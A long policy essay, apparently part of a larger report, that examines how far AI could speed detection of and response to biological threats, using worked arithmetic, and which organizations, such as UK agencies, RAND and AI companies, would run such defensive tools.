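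A separate White House office for pandemic preparedness had 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). The New Republic's *Trump’s Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person* reports only one employee, who took over an empty office in July and works with a director at the National Security Council. SEJ's count might include that director. AI can summarize reports for such a small team, but it can't settle a dispute between two agencies over who should act.

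International health staff are also in short supply. The World Health Organization had about 9,400 posts at the start of 2025, fewer than the number of people the CDC employed. In November 2025, it expected to lose roughly a quarter of those posts by mid-2026.

### From the first signal to a diagnosis

In the earlier example of a city whose AI tool flags an unknown pathogen in sewage, the response involves nine tasks: reading the data, identifying the pathogen, interviewing patients, taking samples, designing a countermeasure, testing it, manufacturing it, delivering it and persuading people to accept it.

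AI is well suited to searching clinic records, laboratory results and news reports for unusual patterns around the clock, but such searches are not yet routine across the country. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes outbreak detection as "too reactive" and recommends building a national AI system to combine hospital, sewage, air and genetic data. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* reports a similar recommendation from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in June 2026.

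Most of the difficulty is in combining the data. Gharbia, Sundaram and James point out in *Seeing the Signal Before the Storm* that testing aircraft wastewater has already detected virus variants before clinics did. But the data remain divided among institutions, professions and governments. AI could help write software to connect databases, but the hospitals and agencies that hold the records still have to agree to share them.

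A laboratory identifies a pathogen by reading the genetic material in a sample and comparing it with known sequences. Software can make the comparison quickly and suggest what an unfamiliar sequence might do. Gharbia and her co-authors propose starting with routine tests, sequencing more broadly if something looks odd, and searching for signs of engineering only in rare cases. They want people to make the decisions, because a mistaken claim that someone engineered a virus could cause a diplomatic crisis.

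An AI tool can recommend testing a particular sewer or farm, but a worker has to go there, collect a sample, keep it cold and send it to a laboratory that has staff and supplies.

Public health staff interview patients to learn where they have been and whom they may have infected. A chatbot could ask routine questions in many languages at once, which would help during a large outbreak. But some patients will tell a local nurse things they wouldn't type into a government website, particularly if they fear losing work or getting a relative into trouble. If a patient refuses to isolate, only an official with legal authority can order them to.

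### Making a countermeasure and getting people to take it

AI has probably made its most impressive progress in design. The Pentagon is using AI to assess billions of possible changes to antibodies, partly to prepare for new forms of the coronavirus, according to Washington Post reporting cited in UNN's *Адміністрація Трампа побоюється, що ШІ може спростити створення біологічної зброї*. No laboratory could make and test that many antibodies, so it helps that a computer can rank them, but scientists still have to make and test the promising ones.

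The Belfer Center report notes that a drug designed with AI still has to go through animal studies and human trials. Its predicted benefits are uncertain until those are done. Researchers running a trial have to wait for patients to respond to treatment or, in a vaccine trial, for enough people to catch the disease.

AI might shorten that wait by forecasting where infection rates will be high, which would help researchers choose trial sites. Suppose half of 30,000 volunteers receive a placebo, and the researchers need 150 infections in that group to judge the vaccine. If one person in 10,000 catches the disease each day, the wait is 100 days. At sites with twice that infection rate, it is 50 days.

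Work on manufacturing is at an earlier stage. The Belfer Center report says CEPI is exploring AI for small, automated mRNA vaccine plants that could operate near an outbreak. Factories would still need equipment, ingredients and quality checks.

Vaccination takes a lot of labor. If a city of one million people needs two doses each, and 200 vaccinators can each give 100 doses a day, the campaign takes 100 days. If AI handles scheduling and paperwork well enough for each vaccinator to give 110 doses a day, the campaign takes 91 days. Hiring another 200 vaccinators instead would cut it to 50 days.

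Chatbots can help persuade people, but they aren't necessarily more persuasive than existing methods. In a 2025 randomized trial with 930 vaccine-hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and Britain, a three-minute conversation with a chatbot made parents more willing to have their children vaccinated against HPV, compared with receiving no message. The conversation did no better than official health leaflets, and its effect faded within about two weeks. The trial measured parents' intentions rather than actual vaccinations, and newer models may be more persuasive.

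The leaflets depend on an agency publishing clear advice that people trust. In September 2026, Mother Jones reported that the CDC had made no recommendation on a flu vaccine approved the month before. A chatbot can explain official advice at any hour, but only once the agency has issued it.

### How one slow task limits the whole response

A simple formula shows how much time AI can save when the tasks follow one another. Let f be the fraction of the total time that a task takes, and let s be the number of times faster AI makes it. The fraction of the original time that remains is

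(1 − f) + f/s.

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole program.

Suppose, for illustration, that a response takes 300 days: 20 to detect and identify the disease, 10 to design a vaccine, 120 for trials, 90 for manufacturing, and 60 to deliver the vaccine and persuade people to take it. Design takes one-thirtieth of the time, so f is 1/30. If AI makes design ten times faster, the response takes 29/30 + 1/300, or 97 percent, of the original time. That is 291 days, and instant design would save only one more day.

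| What AI speeds up | Length of response | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Design, 10 times | 291 days | 9 days (3%) |
| Manufacturing, 1.5 times | 270 days | 30 days (10%) |
| Trials, 2 times | 240 days | 60 days (20%) |
| Design, manufacturing and trials, by these amounts | 201 days | 99 days (33%) |
| Everything except delivery and persuasion, 10 times | 84 days | 216 days (72%) |

Modest improvements to the long tasks save far more time than a dramatic improvement to design. In the last row, delivery and persuasion take 60 of the remaining 84 days.

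Design took an even smaller share of the development time for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020, and Moderna and American government scientists settled on a vaccine design two days later. Regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved only two of those 342 days. Finding a good design can take much longer for antibodies and conventional drugs, so AI could save more time on those.

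Delivering the vaccine nine days earlier may still be worthwhile. If 1,000 people a day are dying and the vaccine would prevent half of those deaths, doing so would save about 4,500 lives.

The formula also leaves out the benefit of a better design. Suppose a vaccine has a 50 percent chance of passing its trials and the designers start again whenever one fails. They will need two attempts on average, which raises the expected response time from 300 days to 430. If AI raises the chance of success to 80 percent, they will need 1.25 attempts on average, and the expected response time will be about 333 days. Avoiding failed trials would therefore save about 97 days, even if design is no faster. In an emergency, governments would probably test several vaccines at once, which would reduce this benefit.

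The result also changes when tasks overlap. During COVID-19, companies began manufacturing vaccines before trials had ended. If all 90 days of manufacturing in the example took place during the 120-day trial, the response would take 210 days, and faster manufacturing would save no time. Halving the trial would save only 30 days, because manufacturing would still take 90 days.

Software patches also depend on people to install them, so in the earlier example a much faster maintainer cut the 58 days of exposure by only 22 percent. But owners can set some software to update automatically, and a health department can't do anything comparable with vaccines.

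### Would AI help small departments most?

Thinly staffed agencies arguably have the most to gain from AI. An AI analyst might help a large city with 20 epidemiologists find a few more outbreaks, but it would give a department with no epidemiologists an ability it lacked.

AI could also free people from paperwork. Leider and colleagues estimate that state and local health departments employ about 59,000 full-time equivalents in office support, finance and operations. If AI did a third of that work, it would free the time of nearly 20,000 full-time workers, more than all the epidemiologists, statisticians, laboratory workers and preparedness workers combined. Some of the administrative staff could then help run vaccination clinics or call patients.

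Small departments that lack analysts may also lack the staff to adopt AI tools. Somebody has to choose a tool, negotiate a contract, check that the tool complies with privacy law and connect it to hospital records. There are only about two information technology specialists for every three local departments, and many of them work in the larger ones.

Health department staff have to check the alerts that an outbreak-detection tool produces. Suppose a tool watches 100 streams of data, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a false alarm on any day. The department will get an average of one false alarm a day. If each takes three hours to investigate, false alarms will take up 21 hours a week, more than half of one employee's time. If the tool also catches two real outbreaks a year that the department would have missed, there will be more than 180 false alarms for each of those outbreaks.

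A better tool, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, could make this manageable, because checking would take about two hours a week. AI could also do part of the checking, as it does in cybersecurity, by looking for related cases and discarding obvious errors. A person would still have to call the hospital, order a new test or decide whether the alert is serious enough to wake the health officer.

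Time saved on paperwork may not go to outbreak work. Snohomish County's health department cut administrative positions to balance its budget, and a department in that situation could use AI to save money instead of reassigning staff. The Daily Herald also reported that Washington's state health department could no longer give local departments a free after-hours call service. An AI tool could monitor for outbreaks overnight in a county like Snohomish, but the county would have to pay someone to answer the alerts.

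## Who would run AI defensive tools in biology

A county that uses AI to monitor overnight for outbreaks has to decide who will respond to the alerts. A bank that searches its own software for flaws has the authority, data, money, staff, motive and practical means to fix them. In biology, these are usually spread across different organizations.

### Seven candidates

The table rates seven kinds of organization that might run AI tools for biodefense. Legal authority means the right to make decisions that bind other people, such as ordering a patient to isolate. The power to act means the practical ability to respond to a warning. The ratings are judgments about a typical rich country, and some organizations will do better or worse.

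| Candidate | Legal authority | Data | Money | Staff | Motive | Power to act on a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health agencies | Yes | Partial, in separate systems | Public and insecure | Too few | Strong | Yes, with help from others |
| Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories | Over their own premises | Good on their own patients | Mostly for patient care | Skilled but busy | Strong for their own patients | Inside the building |
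| DNA-synthesis companies | Only to refuse an order | Orders and customers | From sales | A few screeners | Weak without rules | Can stop an order |
| Drug companies and CEPI | None | Trials and products | Depends on buyers or donors | Skilled | Profit, or CEPI's mission | Can develop a countermeasure |
| Defense agencies | Mostly over the military | Intelligence and specialist tests | Substantial | Specialists | Strong for deliberate attacks | Good equipment, limited role among civilians |
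| AI companies | Only over their users | Users' requests | Large | Many in AI, few in outbreaks | Mixed | Can block a user |
| Philanthropies and start-ups | None | What partners share | Limited | Small teams | Strong | Very little |

Of the candidates, public health agencies come closest to being as well placed as the bank, because they have legal authority and a duty to protect everyone. But many lack the staff and steady funding to use a new tool well. The other candidates could supply some of what these agencies lack.

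Hospitals are often the first to see a new disease, and a fast diagnosis helps their own patients. By July 2026, 18 hospital sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) were setting up or running metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, for patients with severe respiratory illness. The UK government's yearly progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), gives an average time to diagnosis of seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests. If an outbreak doubles every three days, starting the response two days sooner means about 37 percent fewer infections when the response begins.

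These results can also help people outside the hospital. In Britain, eight large hospital sites send data to a national platform led by the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). Between October 2025 and March 2026, the platform detected microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90 percent of about 900 samples. That figure doesn't measure how often the microbes were in fact the cause, or how often the results changed a patient's treatment. Still, the arrangement lets hospitals run the tests they have a reason to run, while UKHSA looks for national patterns.

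DNA-synthesis companies can stop some threats before anyone makes them by screening orders, but they may need rules to give them a reason to do so. In July the British government was still deciding whether to turn its voluntary screening guidance into law. The American government has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require companies to screen orders. Coller, in *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, supports the bill but warns that a single screening failure would be enough to let a threat through. Even perfect screening would not prevent natural outbreaks.

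Drug companies have the skills to use AI well, but their commercial interests may lead them to work on things other than biodefense. Moulange gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine before largely shelving it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. Coller wants a permanent public program modeled on Operation Warp Speed, through which the American government bought vaccine manufacturing capacity in 2020 before a vaccine was ready. He thinks only a law could keep such a program going, because it might go unused for decades.

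Defense agencies are better suited to investigating whether someone engineered a pathogen than to running everyday surveillance. They have secure laboratories and specialists in deliberate attacks, and they don't need a commercial market for what they develop. But most outbreaks are natural, some patients would hesitate to give samples or names to the military, and secrecy could delay a public warning.

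Start-ups can develop tools quickly, but they still need customers. Red Queen Bio, which uses AI to design antibody drugs, has raised $36 million, according to Under30CEO's *Startup Funding News*. OpenAI led its first funding round, of $15 million, in 2025. Private investment has paid for early development, but the company still needs public money because its likely buyers are governments and health systems.

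### The arrangements of 2026

In October 2026 the British government announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, with £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for biosurveillance and countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The official statement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, says OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The lab's headline total is therefore up to £300 million, but only the government's £100 million can pay for salaries, sequencing machines or sewage samples.

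The lab will be an independent nonprofit and will first work on detecting threats earlier and developing countermeasures faster. It will work with UKHSA, the animal health agency, the medicines regulator and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will contribute research and tools. The statement gives the lab no power to order a response, so public agencies would have to act on what it finds.

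*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes a British strategy of forming AI institutions outside existing departments. A separate lab may recruit AI specialists more easily and start work sooner. But its tools will help only if UKHSA and the other agencies adopt them, and the UK government acknowledged in July that it had been "too often risk-averse" about deploying new technology. The government announced the lab without giving details of its remit and operations, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

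The same package included £130 million for cyber defense, which adds to what British companies already spend on their own systems.

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program began in May 2026. It gives selected developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life science research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*. Researchers, public health teams and "mission-driven organizations" can apply, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. OpenAI also offers access to selected American and allied government bodies.

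The early partners' work was mostly still at the planning stage. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* reports that Fourth Eon Biosecurity planned to test the model for screening DNA orders, and that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to add it to a protein-engineering system. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining how it could help scientists choose promising countermeasures, and CEPI was getting access for its work on faster vaccines. None of the four is a local health department, and the announcement doesn't report any outbreak detected or drug finished using the model.

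Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a similar effort in July and said they had more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups (The Next Web, *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*).

The Californian start-up Radical Numerics says its model Omnii Defense can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens from their genetic sequences. The model runs on an ordinary laptop with no internet connection, according to TecnoAndroid's *Omnii Defense*, so a remote laboratory could use it without sending sensitive data to a company. TecnoAndroid gives no error rate, which a health agency would need before relying on the model.

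Radical Numerics has also used AI to design a virus that attacks bacteria, and doctors gave it to a patient with a serious infection. The Week's *Scientists have deployed an AI-designed virus* reports that the company hasn't disclosed the patient's outcome and that no independent scientists have formally reviewed the study. Outsiders have little evidence beyond the company's own claims for either the virus or Omnii Defense, though the virus work can't show whether Omnii Defense identifies pathogens accurately.

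Some less publicized government systems are already in use. Britain's Biothreats Radar, which is separate from an American proposal with a similar name, combines government data with public reports of outbreaks. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) also uses AI tools to study drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which bird flu strains might infect people.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who has access | Who acts on results | What it had delivered by late 2026 |
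|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Government, with credits from OpenAI and Anthropic | The lab and its partners | Public agencies | Funding and partners announced |
| Rosalind Biodefense | OpenAI | Vetted developers and government bodies | The users or their customers | Model access and early projects |
| Omnii Defense | Radical Numerics, for development | No customers named | Whoever runs it | A model, with no published error rate found |
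| UK Biothreats Radar | Government | 14 departments and agencies | The same bodies | In use, including during a 2026 hantavirus outbreak |

### An unfamiliar sequence in the sewage

If the city in the earlier example, with an unknown pathogen in its sewage, were in England, the signal might never appear because the city might not be taking part in the testing. UKHSA has built a system that collects and analyzes wastewater from 31 sites. It supports tests for 12 priority pathogens, but a test for a known pathogen can't identify a new one. That takes metagenomic sequencing, and in July the UK government was planning a broader pilot in towns, hospitals and transport hubs.

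If the city's sewage does go through such a test, a UKHSA analyst would probably see the result first. Most unfamiliar sequences in sewage come from harmless microbes that scientists haven't cataloged. Suppose each sample produces 50 million genetic fragments and the AI tool wrongly flags one in a million. That would produce 50 false flags per sample, or 1,550 from one round of testing at 31 sites. The analyst could ignore a sequence until several fragments seem to come from the same organism, or until its level rises from one week to the next, but waiting would give a real outbreak time to spread.

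Next, somebody has to confirm the finding. UKHSA could take another sample and check whether hospital patients have the same sequence, although only eight large hospital sites were sending data to the national platform in July. If nobody is ill, the sequence might have come from a farm, and the animal health agency would need to investigate. A government data service, whose catalog listed 49 pathogen datasets in July, now helps departments find and request one another's records, but analysts still have to wait for a dataset's owner to share it.

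If the sequence looked engineered, the case would also go to the UK Microbial Forensics Consortium, a network of laboratories led by Dstl. Its scientists would have to keep a record of everyone who handled the sample, in case it became evidence in court. In July the consortium had draft procedures for this and expected to declare an initial operating capability in 2027.

Someone would have to pay for further testing before anyone knew whether the threat was real. Daily samples from 200 more sites for two weeks, at £500 each, would cost £1.4 million. That is a small sum for a government, but somebody needs the authority to spend it that day. The Integrated Security Fund, a cross-government budget, paid for UKHSA's wastewater project. Hospitals have their own budgets for testing patients, but these may not cover tests done only to trace an outbreak.

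Officials then have to decide whom to tell. Suppose a public warning would cost £50 million in canceled trips and lost business, and would prevent £1 billion in harm if the threat was real. It would be worth issuing once the chance of a real threat passed 5 percent. An alert to doctors might cost only £100,000 and prevent £100 million in harm, so it would be worth sending once the chance passed 0.1 percent. UKHSA could therefore tell doctors what to look for long before it warned the public. A false public alarm might also make people slower to believe the next one.

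No single official could order the whole response. In England, a local council can ask a magistrate to order a person to isolate, and ministers can make wider rules. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own health ministers. A new vaccine would involve more organizations. The response could stall with any of them, even if the tool was right from the start.

Agencies that share authority can still respond quickly. After an outbreak of Andes hantavirus began on the cruise ship MV Hondius in April 2026, UKHSA led a response with the health service, the Foreign Office, the armed forces and other bodies. They sent a mobile laboratory to Saint Helena, and the military parachuted medical staff and supplies onto the remote island of Tristan da Cunha. But those officials had sick passengers and a known virus, while officials acting on the first sewage signal would have no patient or diagnosis.

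### RAND's layered strategy

The sewage case begins after a pathogen has started to spread. RAND (2026) published a strategy in August that also covers the earlier steps towards an AI-enabled biological attack. It has nine measures:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open-source models and controlled access to sensitive systems.
- One expands the screening of customers and of products that could help someone make a weapon.
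- Three aim to deter attackers through early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid outbreak response.
- Two aim to detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

The strategy focuses on disasters at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, says in RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that an attacker might get around any single safeguard. Restricting materials might stop a person working alone, but a government's weapons program could find another supplier. RAND thinks the risk of getting caught may do more to discourage such well-funded attackers. Axios notes that the strategy also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, since an attacker has less to gain if health agencies can contain the outbreak.

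Some warning signs look harmless until someone combines them. Suppose one customer in a million intends to make a weapon. An odd DNA order, a worrying series of questions to an AI model, and a false business address are each 100 times as likely to come from that person as from anyone else. One sign raises the chance that a customer intends to make a weapon to about one in 10,000, which is too low to justify much of an investigation. Two signs raise it to about one in 100, and all three raise it to about one in two.

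If someone were planning a biological attack, a DNA company would have their order, an AI company would have the questions they asked, and an equipment supplier might have their address. These companies may be in different countries, and privacy law and commercial secrecy limit what they can share with one another. A health or intelligence agency could ask for the records, but it might not know there was a reason to. This is why RAND argues that detection needs shared infrastructure that no company, agency or nation can build alone.

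The calculation assumes that the three signs are unrelated among innocent people, which is often untrue. A vaccine researcher might place odd orders and ask worrying questions for the same legitimate reason. A scientist would have to review the combined evidence, and a researcher under suspicion would need a quick way to clear themselves.

A shared database would also hold sensitive information about many innocent people, and thieves or a future government could misuse it. Companies could reduce this danger by sharing only cases that their own staff had found suspicious, under legal limits on who may see them and for how long. But they would then miss some attackers whose separate actions all looked innocent.

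RAND warns that some of its measures will take years to build and that several will work poorly if the United States acts alone. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a January workshop where 22 participants proposed safeguards and outlined who would be responsible for them.

### Getting a tool into use

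Moulange, who wrote before the British lab and Rosalind Biodefense existed, argues that people who build defensive AI often neglect its users. A researcher may publish a tool that promises faster vaccine development without asking vaccine developers whether they need it. If the instructions are poor, it could take the developers a month to fit the tool into their work. Companies are less likely to make this mistake because customers won't pay for a useless product, but many biodefense tools have no paying customers.

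He wants funders and developers to check in advance that the intended users want a tool. They should then give those users early versions to learn from and suggest changes to, and measure whether the tool improves the users' work. He also wants the people working on national defense to get new AI models before others do, but slow government computer systems and difficult procurement rules often mean they get them later.

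Moulange proposes randomized trials with expert defenders, like the trials that test whether AI helps students do laboratory work. A health agency could give 40 outbreak teams the same simulated sewage data and let a random 20 use an AI tool. It could compare how quickly the two groups identified the threat and how many false alarms they raised. The tool might not help. An analysis by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND, listed by Homeland Security Newswire, found that AI models frequently gave novices incorrect advice in a 2025 laboratory trial. Experts might notice such errors, but checking for them would take time.

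Moulange also recommends choosing technologies that help defenders more than attackers. His example is tools that trace a pathogen to its source, which he argues offer attackers no advantage. That claim may be too strong for a detector that anyone can run in private, because an attacker could learn what it misses. A company selling such a detector may need to check its customers, which would slow the detector's spread to small laboratories.

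The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds AI to the Commission's list of priority technologies for the United States. It recommends investment in six areas:

- surveillance and forecasting across human, animal, plant and environmental data
- diagnosis, countermeasure discovery and response planning
- tools that trace a pathogen to its source
- watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated sequences
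- secure facilities for testing AI models before release
- screening at DNA companies, automated laboratories and similar places, updated as threats change

The Commission, which is privately funded, also wants the government and AI companies to share information with each other. Companies need to know about biological threats to design good safeguards, and agencies need access to the best commercial models to understand what those models can do. The Commission says the datasets, test facilities and experts must be ready before a crisis. Its brief doesn't include a budget or specify which agency would run each system, so Congress and the White House would still have to choose the operators.

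### One center or many local operators

One argument for running the tools centrally is that it would take fewer staff. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five full-time employees. If each of the more than 3,300 local health departments in the United States did so, they would need over 16,000 people, more than twice the number of epidemiologists and statisticians in all state and local health departments. Fifty state centers, each with three people on duty at all hours, would need 750.

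A center can also compare results from different places. One unusual sewage result might mean nothing, but the same sequence in five cities would be alarming, and no city could detect that pattern from its own data alone. A commentary in War on the Rocks criticizes modern biodefense for "fragmented institutions optimizing for narrow mandates". A proposal in The Republic of Agora (2026) would make the CDC the lead agency for combining federal biosurveillance data and create an intelligence unit for biological threats.

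The main objection is that everyone would then depend on the center. The CDC has lost about 30 percent of its staff, and a new administration could change its priorities. A single national tool would have the same blind spots everywhere. The UK government warns that an attacker might corrupt the biological data used to train AI. Local staff may also recognize an innocent explanation that a distant analyst would miss, such as a farm that drains into the sewer.

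Some central functions could have backups. States could keep their own copies of the data, and a few regional laboratories could run different tools and compare the results. This would cost more than a single system but much less than a full monitoring team in every county. Local departments would still take the samples, talk to the hospitals and carry out the response.

Under the British plan, departments would share equipment and expertise but keep their own responsibilities. That could work well for sequencing, since the same machine can read samples from sewers and rivers. It is less clear who would decide which department goes first if two needed the machine on the same day.

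### Depending on AI companies

Private AI models give public agencies abilities they would struggle to build themselves, but the companies control the terms of access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for example, requires a customer to vouch for the information on its application form. Some vetting is sensible for models that could help an attacker, but a company that can refuse or withdraw access also influences who may defend the public. A health agency could lose a tool during an outbreak because of a dispute over its use.

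Free credits also create a financial dependence. Suppose the British lab spreads its £100 million of public money and £200 million of company support evenly over five years. It would have £20 million a year in cash and £40 million in AI services. If prices stayed the same, it would need to triple its cash budget to continue as before when the support ended. If the price of the same AI work had fallen by 90 percent, replacing the support would cost only £4 million a year. The risk from this dependence is therefore greatest if the lab relies on the newest and most expensive models.

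The companies also have several interests at once. OpenAI supplies models to biodefense researchers, invests in a biodefense start-up and sells technology that could increase the threat. Anthropic's head of international affairs, Matt Clifford, used to advise the British prime minister on AI, according to Reid. These overlapping roles make it more important for the British government to publish the terms of its agreement. They don't show that the agreement is a bad one, and people who have worked in both government and industry may understand the problem better.

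The companies can reply that refusing their help would leave health agencies with worse tools, while attackers used whatever they could get. They also have good reason to help, since a biological attack involving one of their models would be a disaster for them as well as the public. A government with several suppliers also has some bargaining power. The British lab expects support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it may be able to switch if one withdraws, provided it doesn't build its systems around a single company's model.

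Public agencies can protect themselves further by keeping control of the data and test results and by requiring continued access during an emergency. They could also keep a simpler model that runs on their own computers. Agency staff would have to update it regularly, because an old copy might miss newer threats. They would also have to practice occasionally without the company's model.
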